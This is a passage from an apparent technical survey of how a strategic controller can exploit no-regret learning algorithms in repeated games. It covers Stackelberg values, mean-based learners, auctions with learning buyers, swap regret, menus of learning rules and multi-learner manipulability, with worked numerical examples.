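Deng and colleagues prove that a controller can get close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner that has no weakly dominated action. An action is weakly dominated if some mix of the learner's other actions does at least as well whatever the controller does. The controller has to know the game but not which algorithm the learner uses.

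A controller that plays the Stackelberg strategy in every round can't rely on the learner to settle on the response the controller wants, because this strategy often leaves the learner indifferent between that response and another. In Conitzer's game, for example, the even mix of Up and Down makes the learner indifferent between Left and Right, so it could play Left forever without any regret.

The proof breaks the tie by mixing a second strategy into the controller's Stackelberg strategy. Let b be the reply the controller wants. No mix of the learner's other actions does as well as b against every controller strategy, so by Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, the controller has a strategy α′ against which b beats each other action by at least a margin κ > 0. The controller plays its Stackelberg strategy with probability 1 − δ and α′ with probability δ. This makes b the only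 best response, and each round in which the learner plays another action adds at least δκ to its regret on average. A learner with total regret R can therefore play other actions in at most R/(δκ) rounds.

In Conitzer's game, α′ is Down, which makes Right better than Left by 1 for the learner. Setting δ to 0.02 gives a mix of 49% Up and 51% Down, which earns the controller 2.49 per round when the learner plays Right. Over a million rounds, Hartline's bound limits the total regret of multiplicative weights to about 1,665, so the learner plays Left in at most about 83,000 rounds on average. The controller earns 2 points less in each of those rounds, so it still averages at least 2.32 per round. This guarantee rises toward 2.49 as the game gets longer, and in a long enough game the controller can use a smaller δ to get closer to its Stackelberg value of 2.5.

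The condition about dominated actions matters because the controller can't break some ties. Suppose two of the learner's actions always give the learner the same payoff, but only one of them is good for the controller. The Stackelberg value is calculated on the assumption that the learner picks that one, but the controller can't give the learner a reason to.

The floor can also fail when there is more than one learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which one learner chooses T or B and another chooses L or R. Both learners earn 1 at (T, L) and at (B, R), and 0 otherwise. The controller has only one action. It earns 1 at (T, R), loses 1 at (B, L) and gets 0 when the learners match. Every Nash equilibrium between the learners gives the controller an average of 0. But D'Andrea constructs two no-regret rules that together cycle through (T, L), (B, R)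 and (B, L). Each learner earns 2 points every three rounds, as much as its best fixed action would have earned, while the controller loses a third of a point per round on average.

The problem is that the learners' moves become correlated, whereas players in a Nash equilibrium randomize independently. D'Andrea proves a lower guaranteed payoff against learners with no internal regret, a close relative of swap regret. It is based on correlated equilibria, patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. The controller can guarantee nearly what its best fixed strategy would earn if the learners always answered with the correlated equilibrium worst for the controller.

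### When the floor is also the ceiling

In a constant-sum game, the learner's security guarantee also limits the controller. If the two payoffs add up to C and the learner averages at least its security level s, the controller averages at most C − s. By the minimax theorem, C − s is the controller's security level, and in these games it equals the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues conclude that against a no-regret learner, the controller's average advantage per round over that value goes to zero as the game gets longer.

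They prove the same for any game in which the learner has only two actions, A and B. Switching the learner to "always B" would change only the rounds in which it played A. If its regret is low, A must therefore have been nearly a best response to the controller's average play in those rounds. The Stackelberg value is the most the controller can earn from a strategy to which the learner best-responds, so the controller can't have averaged much more than that in those rounds. The same reasoning applies to the rounds in which the learner played B.

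The prisoner's dilemma is such a game, which is why even an extortioner earns only about 1 per round there against a no-regret learner.

The argument fails with three actions. Comparing the learner's record with "always C" means replacing its action both in the rounds where it played A and in those where it played B. A loss in one group can cancel a gain in the other, so overall regret can be low even if the learner chose badly for much of the game.

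### A game in which the controller earns more

To take advantage of this, the controller has to predict what the learner will do. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the class of learners for which this is easy. A learner is mean-based if it almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is clearly behind another's. Formally, a learner in a game of T rounds is γ-mean-based if, whenever an action's total past payoff is more than γT points behind another's, the learner plays that action with probability at most γ. It is mean-based if γ goes to zero as T grows. With γ = 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, an action more than 50 points behind has at most a 5% chance of being played.

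Multiplicative weights is mean-based, and so are common variants of Exp3, its counterpart for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. In *Mean-based algorithms*, Durmann and Kleber (2026) contrast this property, which describes what the learner will do next, with low regret, which is a guarantee about how well it has done so far.

Deng and colleagues' game with a Stackelberg value of 0, outlined earlier, shows what a controller can do with that knowledge. The controller picks the row, and its payoff is listed first. The game gives the learner a small positive payoff at (Top, Left), set to 0.05 here.

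| | Left | Mid | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, 0.05 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The controller wants to reach (Bottom, Right), where it earns 2. It can't do this by commitment, because a learner that expects Bottom plays Mid. The table shows how the learner responds to each mix.

| Probability of Top | Learner's best response | Controller's average payoff |
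| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 50% | Mid | −2 |
| 50% to about 95% | Right | 0 at 50%, then falling |
| Above about 95% | Left | 0 |

The Stackelberg value is therefore 0, but the controller can do much better by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The first learner we consider starts with Left and then always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | What the learner plays next |
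| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 25 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 525 | 0 | −475 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −475 | 0 | 0 | (end of game) |

In the first 500 rounds, the learner plays Left and the controller earns nothing. When the controller switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within 25 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the better reply to Bottom, but it is still 475 points behind because of the first half and only catches up as the game ends. The controller earns 2 in each of those 475 rounds, averaging 0.95 per round over the whole game.

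The learner earns 25 points in the first half, loses 25 just after the switch and gets 0 from then on, for a total of 0. The best fixed actions, Mid and Right, would also have earned 0, so the learner has no external regret. Durmann and Kleber find that any mean-based learner's regret in this game is at most (1.5√γ + 2γ)T, a vanishing fraction of T. They conclude that such learners are "predictable" rather than necessarily exploitable.

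Whether the learner has lost anything depends on the comparison. It averaged 0 per round, the same as if the controller had committed to an even mix, so it lost nothing relative to commitment. But the game also has a Nash equilibrium at (Bottom, Mid), where the learner earns 1 per round and the controller loses 2, so the learner did 1 point per round worse than at that equilibrium. It also passed up 475 points by playing Right instead of Mid after the switch. External regret doesn't reflect this loss because always playing Mid would have lost 500 points in the first half. Swap regret does, and the controller can't exploit a learner this way if the learner keeps its swap regret low.

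A learner that randomizes shifts more gradually, which considerably lowers the controller's average in a short game. Under multiplicative weights with the learning rate that Hartline recommends, Left's lead builds so slowly that the learner often plays Right in the first half, and the controller loses 2 points each time. The controller averages only about 0.24 over 1,000 rounds. If it divides a game of a million rounds in the same way, it averages about 0.89.

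### Moving the running totals

The same idea applies to any game with a mean-based learner. The controller can predict the learner's next action from the learner's running totals alone, and each of the controller's moves changes those totals in a known way. Deng and colleagues therefore treat the totals as the state in a control problem, in which the controller seeks the most profitable path from state to state.

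Only the differences between totals matter, so the state of a learner with three actions is a point in the plane. In the game above, let the first coordinate be Left's lead over Right and the second be Mid's lead over Right. Each round of Top moves the point by (0.05, −1), and each round of Bottom moves it by (−1, 1). The plane is divided into three regions by which action has the highest total. The controller's payoff in each round depends on its own move and the region the point is in.

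The plan above starts at (0, 0) and goes to (25, −500), deep inside the region where the learner plays Left. It then crosses into the region where the learner plays Right at (0, −475) and follows a diagonal to (−475, 0), where the learner is about to switch to Mid.

The game has to end there. If the controller kept playing Bottom, the learner would move to Mid and the controller would lose 2 per round. Going back to Top would be no better, because Right would stay ahead of Left for another 9,500 rounds, and the controller would lose 2 in each of those as well. The controller in this example must therefore know in advance how long the game will last.

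Deng and colleagues show that solving the control problem gives the highest average payoff that a plan fixed in advance can guarantee against every mean-based learner, up to an arbitrarily small loss. They also show that the best route can consist of straight legs with turns only at the borders between regions, because within a region only the average of the controller's moves matters, not their order. Doubling the length of every leg leaves the average payoff unchanged, since the regions are wedges that meet at the origin.

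They conjecture that the best plan is either a single route with no more legs than the learner has actions, or a circuit that the controller repeats, perhaps on a larger scale each time. Finding the best plan can be very hard computationally, even if the controller knows the learner's rule exactly.

An upper limit on the controller's payoff is easier to compute. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) derives one that holds for every no-regret learner. The limit is the highest average payoff the controller can get from any frequencies of the possible pairs of moves, provided only that no fixed action would have given the learner more. Finding it is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. For the three-action game, the best frequencies are 49% (Top, Left) and 51% (Bottom, Right), which give the controller about 1.02 per round, slightly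 more than the simple plan's 0.95.

Brown and colleagues also show that a controller can reach the limit in any game against at least one no-regret learner. That learner follows a schedule agreed in advance and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the controller departs from the schedule too often. But they identify games in which no controller can reach the limit against a mean-based learner, so a controller facing a standard algorithm may be unable to reach it.

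### Selling to a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues first worked out this kind of manipulation for auctions. They had a practical reason to study buyers who learn, because earlier research had found that advertisers' bids on Bing were largely consistent with low regret.

In their model, a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for the item changes at random from round to round. In their main example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time and is otherwise equally likely to be worth 1/2 or 1, so its average value is 1/2. A seller who charges a constant price can earn at most 1/4 per round on average. The seller earns this much at three prices: 1/4, which the buyer always accepts; 1/2, which the buyer accepts half the time; and 1, which the buyer accepts a quarter of the time.

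Now suppose that the buyer is a mean-based learner that keeps a separate record for each value. In each round it can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item at a price that it learns only afterward. The seller gives the item away for the first half of the game and charges 1 for the rest. Over 1,200 rounds, this happens:

| Rounds | Price | Values at which the buyer bids 1 | Expected revenue |
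| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–600 | 0 | All | 0 |
| 601–800 | 1 | All | 200 |
| 801–1,200 | 1 | 1/2 and 1 | 200 |

When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 by bidding 1 in each free round and loses 3/4 by doing so in each later round. Its total gain from bidding 1 at this value therefore stays positive until round 800, and the buyer keeps overpaying until then. When the item is worth 1/2, the gains and losses per round are the same size, so the total stays positive until the end. The seller earns 400 in total, compared with 300 from the best constant price.

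Part of the extra revenue comes from selling the item more often than the seller would at a constant price of 1/2 or 1, rather than from the buyer. The buyer gets a surplus of 1/8 per round, all of it from rounds in which it values the item at 1. It would get the same surplus at a constant price of 1/2, and twice as much at a constant price of 1/4.

With a larger menu of bids, however, the seller can earn nearly the item's full average value, which is 1/2 per round in the example. Braverman and colleagues construct an auction in which the buyer gets the item in almost every round, and the buyer's early gains almost exactly cancel its later losses. The seller doesn't need to know how likely each value is, because the same auction works for all distributions.

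The scheme depends on the buyer being willing to bid more than the item is worth to it. In the first-price and second-price formats that search engines use, overbidding is never better than bidding the item's value, so a sensible buyer wouldn't do it. The seller can still earn more than it would with a constant price by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it over time. In the same example, suppose the seller accepts only bids of 1/2 for the first 400 rounds and then also accepts bids of 1/4, with the buyer paying what it bids. When the buyer's value is 1/2, it switches to the lower bid as soon as it can. When its value is 1, it keeps bidding 1/2 to the end because that bid has accumulated gains over the first 400 rounds. The seller earns 350.

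Braverman and colleagues point out that the buyer's overpaying looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan, since the buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. But the buyer could still protect itself by comparing how it behaves at different values. At a value of 1/2, it would have done better to copy its own behavior at a value of 1/4, when it stopped buying after round 800. Braverman and colleagues design a no-regret algorithm that makes this kind of comparison, and they prove that a seller facing it can't, in the long run, earn more per round than with the best constant price.

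### Small gains in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the controller can't keep earning a fixed amount per round above its Stackelberg value, which is the value of the game. Its total payoff over T rounds can exceed T times that value by up to the learner's total regret. This surplus typically grows roughly with the square root of T.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, trace the surplus to two sources, which *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* calls passive and active. Their results cover the follow-the-regularized-leader family of learners. Such a learner chooses the mix of actions with the highest total past payoff after subtracting a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. A learning rate η sets how much past payoffs count relative to the penalty. Multiplicative weights belongs to this family and gives each action a weight of e to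 the power of η times its total payoff.

Passive surplus arises because the learner needs time to give up its bad actions. Suppose the learner has two actions, one that always loses 1 point to the controller and one that loses nothing, so the value of the game is 0. A multiplicative-weights learner starts by playing the bad action half the time. With η = 0.01, it still plays that action 27% of the time after 100 rounds. As the game continues, the controller's total gain approaches (ln 2)/η, or about 69 points. This limit is a special case of a formula in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024).

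Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend this to the rest of the family. A controller that repeats its max-min strategy, the mix that guarantees it the value of the game, earns a surplus proportional to the number of bad actions divided by η. Whether the surplus stops growing after a finite time depends on the form of the penalty. With a quadratic penalty it does, because the learner drops every bad action completely. A multiplicative-weights learner never drops them completely, so the controller keeps earning small amounts.

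The controller gains nothing from this source in a game such as rock-paper-scissors. The controller's max-min strategy is to play each move a third of the time, and all the learner's replies to it are equally good, so the learner loses nothing whichever reply it picks.

The controller can still earn active surplus by exploiting the learner's delay. Matching pennies is the simplest case. Each player shows heads or tails, and the controller wins 1 point if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The learner starts by showing each side with equal probability. The controller shows heads, which earns it nothing on average but makes tails look better to the learner. With η = 0.01, the learner now shows tails about 50.5% of the time, so the controller shows tails and gains 0.01 points on average. The learner's total payoffs for heads and tails are then both back at zero, so the controller can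 repeat the two moves and earn about 50 points over 10,000 rounds.

Assos and colleagues used this kind of alternation against multiplicative weights. Their method applies to any zero-sum game where two of the learner's best responses to a max-min strategy give the learner different payoffs against some move in that strategy. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that random payoffs usually satisfy this condition, and that the method then also works against other learners in the family, with a surplus proportional to ηT.

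The learner can't eliminate both sources by adjusting its learning rate η. A higher rate makes it drop bad actions sooner but react more strongly to each move. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the results of Assos and colleagues limit the total surplus against multiplicative weights to (ln m)/η + ηT/2, where m is the number of the learner's actions. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this limit is lowest when η is about 0.012, where it is about 118 points, or 0.012 per round. More generally, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that the learner's best choice of η still leaves a surplus that grows with the square root of T.

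*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (October 2026) shows that the controller can earn either kind of surplus without randomizing. For passive surplus, it only needs to play each action about as often in total as the max-min strategy would, in any order. For active surplus, it has to keep the number of times it has played each action within one of the target number throughout the game.

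In zero-sum games, the controller can come close to the optimum with an even simpler rule, which is to play its best response to the learner's current mix in every round. Its total payoff falls short of the optimum by at most the bound on the learner's regret. This short-sighted rule does badly in the three-action game. Bottom never gives the controller a lower payoff than Top in a single round, so the controller would play Bottom from the start, the learner would settle on Mid, and the controller would lose 2 points per round.

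## Learning rules that cannot be manipulated

In the three-action game of the previous section, the learner finished with no external regret even though it played the wrong action for almost half the game. A learner can protect itself against such manipulation by judging each action separately, on the rounds in which it played it.

### Swap regret

Swap regret is the most a learner could have gained by replacing each action, on the rounds where it used that action, with a fixed alternative. Per round, over n rounds, it is

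(1/n) × [ max over swaps f of Σ ( u(f(aᵢ), i) − u(aᵢ, i) ) ],

where aᵢ is the action the learner took in round i and u(a, i) is what action a would have paid in that round. The swap f names a replacement for each action, which may be the action itself. External regret allows only swaps that replace every action with the same one, so a learner with low swap regret also has low external regret.

The table groups the 1,000 rounds of the three-action game by the action the learner played and shows what each action would have earned in each group.

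| Rounds | Left | Mid | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner played Left (500 Top, 25 Bottom) | 0 | −475 | 0 |
| Learner played Right (475 Bottom) | −475 | 475 | 0 |
| Whole game | −475 | 0 | 0 |

If the learner had played Mid in every round where it played Right, it would have earned 475 more points, so its swap regret is 475, or 0.475 per round.

### A separate record for each action

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret rule, and Hartline gives a short proof that it works. The learner runs one copy of the no-regret rule for each of its actions, and each copy is responsible for the rounds in which the learner plays that action. In every round, each copy recommends a mix of actions, and the learner combines these recommendations into one mix.

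The learner chooses its probabilities so that, if it used them to pick a copy and then followed that copy's recommendation, it would play each action with the same probabilities again. Suppose that, with two actions A and B, A's copy recommends playing A 90% of the time and B's copy recommends playing A 30% of the time. The learner then plays A with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. After the round, each copy records the payoffs multiplied by the learner's probability of playing that copy's action. If B would have had a payoff of 1 and A a payoff of 0, A's copy records 0.75 for B, and B's copy records 0.25 for B.

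Because the mix reproduces itself, the copies' payoffs add up to the learner's. Each copy has low external regret, so no single replacement for its action would have earned much more on its share of the rounds. A swap rule makes one such replacement for each action, so the learner's swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' external regrets. If the copies use multiplicative weights, the best bound Hartline cites on swap regret is 2h√((k ln k)/n) per round, for k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h.

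The construction defeats the controller's plan in the three-action game. Suppose, for simplicity, that each copy recommends the action with the highest total in its own record, or its own action if that record is empty. For the first 525 rounds the learner plays Left, and only Left's copy records anything. That copy then recommends Right. Right's copy starts with an empty record, so one round of Bottom is enough to make it recommend Mid. The learner plays Mid for the remaining 474 rounds, and the controller loses 2 in each. Over the whole game, the controller loses about 0.95 per round instead of gaining 0.95.

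### A ceiling on the controller's payoff

Deng and colleagues prove that no controller can do better in the long run than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. As in the argument for two actions, they group the rounds by the learner's action. Replacing the action throughout one group leaves the other groups unchanged, so a loss in one group can't offset a gain in another. Any action the learner plays in a lasting share of rounds must therefore be nearly a best response to the controller's average mix in that action's group, so the controller gets at most about its Stackelberg value there.

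Hartline shows that the controller's average payoff can exceed the Stackelberg value by at most C × r, where r is the learner's swap regret per round and C depends only on the game's payoffs.

A learning rule is non-manipulable if, in the long run, the controller does no better by varying its strategy over time than by playing some fixed mixed strategy. A learner that always plays the same action is trivially non-manipulable, but it can have high external regret. Among no-regret rules, the non-manipulable ones are exactly those with no swap regret. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) completed this characterization in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* by proving that a no-regret rule without the no-swap-regret guarantee is manipulable in some game.

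The controller still has the full advantage of commitment. In Conitzer's game, it can earn 2.49 per round by repeating its mix of Up and Down. A no-swap-regret learner then earns 0.51, just above its security level of 0.5. It would earn 1 at the Nash equilibrium.

The learner does not necessarily gain what the controller loses. In the three-action game, the controller's best plan against a no-swap-regret learner is to play Top in every round. The controller then earns 0 per round and the learner earns 0.05, up from 0 under manipulation. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium. At another equilibrium, (Bottom, Mid), the learner would earn 1 per round, but the controller would lose 2.

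### Menus

Whether a learner should want a non-manipulable rule is therefore a separate question. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) approach it through the outcomes that a rule lets the controller reach. An outcome is a table of how often each pair of moves is played in the long run, which determines both players' average payoffs regardless of the order of play. The menu of a learning rule is the set of all outcomes that a controller can bring about against it, along with all averages of those outcomes. The controller then picks the outcome it likes best from the menu. In *Menus*, a survey of this work, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues therefore treat the choice of a learning rule as a kind of commitment by the learner.

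The menu of a no-swap-regret rule consists of every outcome in which the controller plays a fixed mix and the learner best-responds, plus averages of such outcomes. Except in games with weakly dominated actions, all no-swap-regret rules have this same menu. Every other no-regret rule has a larger menu that contains this one. A stricter measure of regret could not shrink the menu further.

The extra entries make a rule manipulable. In the three-action game, the menu of multiplicative weights includes an outcome close to 50% (Top, Left) and 50% (Bottom, Right). The shortest menu excludes this outcome because the learner plays Right only against Bottom, to which Mid is the better reply. For any extra entry like this, a controller with certain payoffs would prefer it to everything on the shortest menu, and would therefore gain by manipulating the learner.

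Extra entries may help or hurt the learner. To compare rules, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues assume the learner doesn't know the controller's payoffs. One rule Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every possible controller and more against some. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule Pareto-dominates it.

Every no-swap-regret rule is Pareto-optimal, but multiplicative weights and other follow-the-regularized-leader rules are not always Pareto-optimal. The counterexample is a game with the following payoffs for the learner.

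| Learner's action | Controller plays N | Controller plays Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| C | −1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose the controller plays Y two-thirds of the time for 600 rounds and then N for another 600. In the first half, B and C are equally good, and a controller that prefers C can make C slightly better. The learner plays C and gains 100 points. In the second half, C's total falls quickly, but B's total stays above zero until the last round, so the learner plays B and loses the 100 points it gained. It ends with zero points, its security level. If it had played A instead of B, it would have kept the 100 points.

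The learner would do better with a rule whose menu lacks this outcome. Every entry on a no-regret menu gives the learner at least its security level. So a controller that would have chosen the missing outcome must choose one at least as good for the learner, and all other controllers choose as before. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use this argument to show that a no-regret rule whose menu has finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal exactly when the worst outcomes for the learner are the same on its menu as on the shortest menu.

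Infinitely many rules pass the test. A learner can start from the shortest menu and add any outcomes that leave it without external regret and give it more than its security level. Adding outcomes can help if the learner has some idea of what the controller wants. In some known contract problems, both sides earn more when the learner uses a manipulable rule. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), by the same three researchers, shows how a learner that knows how likely different controller payoffs are can construct a rule that comes within any chosen margin of the best average payoff available to it.

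Pareto-optimality is also a weak requirement for rules that are allowed to have regret. A learner can meet it by always playing its action in the outcome it likes best. In the three-action game, this means always playing Mid, which loses 1 in every round against a controller that wants to play Top.

### Private information

Many games are Bayesian, meaning that players have private information, such as how much an item is worth to them. A strategy in a Bayesian game is a plan that names an action for each thing the player might know.

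Low swap regret for each value separately doesn't protect a player in such a game, as Braverman and colleagues' buyer shows. The seller first gives the item away and then charges 1. The buyer's gains and losses from bidding cancel when its value is 1/4 or 1/2, and it never loses by bidding when its value is 1. The buyer therefore has no swap regret at any of the three values, yet the seller earns more than it would from the best constant price.

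The mistake shows up only when we compare whole plans. In the last 400 rounds, the buyer's plan is to bid when the item is worth 1/2 or 1. If it had bid only when the item was worth 1, it would have saved 1/2 in each round in which the item was worth 1/2. That happens in a quarter of the rounds, so it would have saved 50 points on average.

But a player's behavior doesn't always reveal which plans it is mixing. Suppose a buyer has two possible values and bids half the time at each. It could be mixing "always bid" with "never bid", or "bid only when the value is low" with "bid only when it is high". A swap that replaces "always bid" changes the first mixture but not the second, so the amount of swap regret depends on which mixture we use to describe the behavior. The number of plans also grows quickly with the number of possible values. With ten values and two bids there are 1,024 plans, and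 Blum and Mansour's construction would need a copy for each.

Mansour and colleagues proposed polytope swap regret, which uses whichever description is most favorable to the learner in each round. If a learner keeps this regret low, the controller can get no more than its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) proved a converse for rules that use only the learner's own payoffs. If such a rule has high polytope swap regret in one Bayesian game, a controller can exploit it in some Bayesian game, though the controller may have many more actions in that game.

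*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition under which a learner that can see the controller's moves cannot be manipulated. The condition uses a measure called profile swap regret, which depends only on the average outcome of the whole game. If this average can be split into parts, each with a fixed mix for the controller and a fixed strategy for the learner, so that the learner best-responds in every part, then the profile swap regret is zero. In that case, the controller can't have averaged more than its Stackelberg value in any part. Otherwise, profile swap regret is the amount the learner could have gained by best-responding, under the split that makes this gain smallest.

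A learning rule is non-manipulable if and only if its profile swap regret is low. Computing this regret for a finished game is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Even so, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an efficient learning rule that keeps the regret to the order of √T over T rounds.

### Several learners at once

Protection can also fail when a controller faces more than one learner, such as when the owner of an online marketplace deals with many sellers that use pricing algorithms. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) call a set of learning rules jointly non-manipulable if, whatever the controller's payoffs, it can earn as much in the long run from some fixed mix of actions as from any strategy that changes over time. They show that a set of no-swap-regret rules can lack this property.

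One example is a matching game in which the controller and two learners each choose 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 if it matches the controller, and the controller earns 1 if the two learners choose different numbers. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's construction with multiplicative weights. They see the same moves by the controller, so they always have the same probability p of playing 1. They randomize independently, so their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when p is 1/2.

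The controller can keep p close to 1/2 by alternating between 0 and 1, because its counts of the two actions then never differ by more than one. It averages almost exactly 1/2, which it can't achieve with a fixed mix. If it tosses a fair coin in every round, chance will lead it to play one action more often, and both learners will lean toward that action. With the learning rate used in the proof, the controller then averages roughly 0.486. A biased coin would make both learners lean further the same way. The gap that Collina and colleagues prove is much smaller, about 0.00001 per round, but it doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

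The manipulation doesn't hurt the learners here, since each averages about 1/2 in either case. The controller also doesn't beat its usual Stackelberg value, which assumes that learners break ties in the controller's favor. Against a fair coin, all the learners' replies are equally good, so under that assumption one learner would always play 0, the other would always play 1, and the controller would earn 1. But the manipulation breaks the guarantee that the controller has no reason to vary its play. Collina and colleagues value that guarantee mainly for its simplicity, because learners can reason more easily about an opponent that plays the same way in every round.

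They also construct rules that restore it. The learners try to keep average play close to a target set, which contains the outcomes where the controller plays a fixed mix and the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium among themselves. Each learner keeps the same tally of how far actual play has strayed from a running series of target outcomes. Before every round, each learner considers an imaginary game in which the learners have their real payoffs, but the imaginary controller earns more by pushing play further in the direction it has already strayed. The learners compute a Nash equilibrium of this game, and each plays its own part.

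In that equilibrium, the imaginary controller is already pushing as hard as it can, so the real controller can't push harder. The distance between average play and the target set after T rounds is therefore at most √(2/T), or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. A further modification lets a controller with a fixed strategy reach every outcome in the set. The learners must know one another's payoffs and agree in advance how to choose among equilibria, but they don't need to know the controller's payoffs or share random numbers. ChatGPT 5.6 produced the first version of the algorithm, including its key insights.

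However, the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and no fast general method for this is known. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. Their proof takes any game between two learners and adds a controller that can bet on either learner's gain from switching to a particular action. The controller can profit whenever the learners are not playing an equilibrium, so learners who keep its average profit near zero must be finding approximate equilibria. If they could always do so quickly, a standard assumption in complexity theory would be false. The only earlier rules that protect several learners apply to repeated auctions of a single item, whose special structure makes the problem easier.

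The scheme also depends on every learner following it. In a modified version, each learner compares the payoffs it receives with those it should expect if the others comply. If the difference becomes too large, the learner switches permanently to its own no-swap-regret rule. It keeps its individual guarantee, but the joint guarantee no longer holds. To monitor the others, each learner must also play completely at random in a small share of rounds (10% in a game of 10,000 rounds).

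### What protection costs

Protection from manipulation slows learning even for a single learner. With k possible bids, Hartline's bound for swap regret is √k times the bound for external regret, so a learner with 20 possible bids needs 20 times as many rounds to get the same guarantee for swap regret as for external regret.

A small regret can also leave the controller with a large advantage. Hartline gives a game of this type, shown here with the learner's payoff second:

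| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The controller's Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever the controller plays Up with positive probability. But a learner that always played Left against Up would have a swap regret of only 0.01 per round, and the controller would earn 1. The constant C in Hartline's formula is 100 here. If the learner's rule has to allow for payoffs as large as 1, it takes about 5.5 million rounds for the bound on its swap regret to guarantee that the controller averages at most 0.1 per round. A rule with low external regret has the same problem in this game, because the learner's choice barely affects its own payoff.

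Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, simulated how much a player loses by learning more slowly when its opponent is also learning. They paired multiplicative weights and Blum and Mansour's construction in several games of 1,000 rounds and ran each pairing 100 times. Both rules used the same learning rate. One of the games was the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to choose the same action but each prefers a different one. A player earns 1 if both choose its favorite, 0.1 if both choose the other player's favorite, and 0 if they choose different actions. The table gives a player's average payoff per round with each rule (averaged over both roles in the battle of the sexes).

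| Game | Opponent's rule | With multiplicative weights | With no-swap-regret rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-price auction | Multiplicative weights | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Second-price auction | No-swap-regret | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Battle of the sexes | Multiplicative weights | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Battle of the sexes | No-swap-regret | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| First-price auction | Multiplicative weights | 0.07 | 0.11 |
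| First-price auction | No-swap-regret | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Either | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the stronger no-swap-regret rule usually lowers a player's payoff and raises its opponent's. But in their first-price auctions, the player using this rule earned more against both kinds of learner, probably because slow learners take longer to bid their profits away.

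They trace the differences to learning speed. Blum and Mansour's construction divides each payoff among the copies, so with k actions it initially learns about k times more slowly. In the battle of the sexes, both players begin by choosing at random. The faster learner soon settles on its favorite action, and the slower one then has to adapt. This is the opposite of the Red King effect, in which the slower side gets the larger share. Xu and colleagues point out that the slower player would not have had this disadvantage if both had started by playing their favorite actions.

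Raising the no-swap-regret player's learning rate to compensate almost eliminated the gap in the battle of the sexes. Against multiplicative weights, the two rules then earned 0.54 and about 0.55. In the auctions, which had about 20 possible bids, the same correction was too large and made the no-swap-regret player the faster learner. It then earned 0.16 against multiplicative weights in the second-price auction, twice as much as another multiplicative-weights player did.

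These simulations measure the cost of protection but not its benefit, because neither player was a controller trying to manipulate the other.

### Taking the other player's response into account

Slow learning is a practical problem that a better algorithm might reduce. A more basic limitation is that swap regret, like external regret, holds the other player's moves fixed. As a result, no-regret rules cannot sustain mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

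Policy regret is meant to fix this. It compares the learner's payoff with what the best fixed policy would have earned, given how opponents would have responded to that policy. The two measures can rank the same players in opposite order. The table shows 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, with constant cooperation and constant defection as the comparison policies.

| Learner's play | Payoff | Swap regret | Policy regret |
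| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

A learner that knows the payoffs can calculate its swap regret from the record of the game. It can't calculate its policy regret this way, because the record doesn't show how the other player would have responded to a different policy. It has to try the policies out, but if it tries defecting against a player using a grim trigger strategy, that player will defect in every later round.

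Low policy regret also exposes a learner to extortion, because the best policy against an extortioner is to cooperate in every round. Low swap regret prevents this, but only because the learner defects against everyone.

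## What the controller must know and compute

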